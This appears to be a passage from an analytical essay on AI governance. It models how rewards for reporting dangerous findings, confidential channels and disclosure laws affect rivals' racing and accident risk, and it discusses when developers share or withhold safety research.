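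| Reward for reporting | Projects that issue a public warning | Chance that the rival speeds up after one | Change in accident risk (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8% | 11% | −0.02 |
| 1.7 (the best level) | 2.6% | 38% | −0.04 |
| 3.25 | 4.2% | 61% | −0.02 |
| 6.25 | 7.7% | 100% | +0.08 |
| 3.25, with a confidential channel as well | 4.9% | 8% | −0.16 |

A moderate reward leads companies to share warnings they would otherwise have withheld. A large reward leads them to share even more, but it also makes the rival certain to speed up, and each warning then does more harm than good. Because the number of warnings still rises, a regulator who counted only warnings would wrongly conclude that the policy was working.

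The confidential channel in the last row lets companies report to defenders without their rivals finding out. In the example, it reaches fewer defenders, so a confidential report lowers the risk by 2 points instead of 3. Adding the channel still makes the whole system more than six times as effective at the same reward. About a third of the advanced companies that report do so confidentially. The rest keep reporting publicly only if a public warning now provokes the rival much less often.

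The example also suggests caution about laws that force companies to publish every dangerous finding. Under such a law, the rival would see unselected results, conclude that the company was probably ahead, and always speed up. Each published finding would raise the risk by 1 point, while a compulsory confidential report would lower it by 2. These figures depend on inputs chosen for the example, and nobody has measured how rivals respond to real warnings. A compulsory rule might also change which tests companies run.

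Under GovAI's plan, developers would notify one another of failed tests. Without an agreement to pause, those notices could speed up the race. A pause removes much of this problem, because rivals who have agreed to stop can't openly respond to a warning by speeding up.

### What to share freely

Verification methods and common safety protocols are the easiest research to share because they reveal little that would help a rival build stronger AI. A pause would also require them. Governments could start sharing them before they agree on anything else, as the United States did with nuclear locks. Tools that speed up safety research in general are also worth sharing if they don't speed up capability research just as much.

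Companies should usually send specific warnings to defenders first, through a confidential channel if one exists. Publishing the warnings makes more sense when there are too many defenders to reach privately or when the rival has already agreed to hold back.

The case for sharing alignment methods that make a dangerous system somewhat safer is harder to judge. Withholding them helps only if fear of an accident is restraining the rival. A leader who thinks the risk is near zero will race with or without the research, so sharing it can only make that race safer. The same is true of two companies that are already racing and expect no agreement. Until an agreement is in sight, withholding safety research to keep rivals afraid would make the race more dangerous for the sake of a pause that may never happen.

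That changes once serious negotiations begin. The parties could then keep publishing what they have already found but reserve new results, joint testing and shared computing power for those who comply. They would have to decide this before they finish the research, because they can't bargain with results they have already published.
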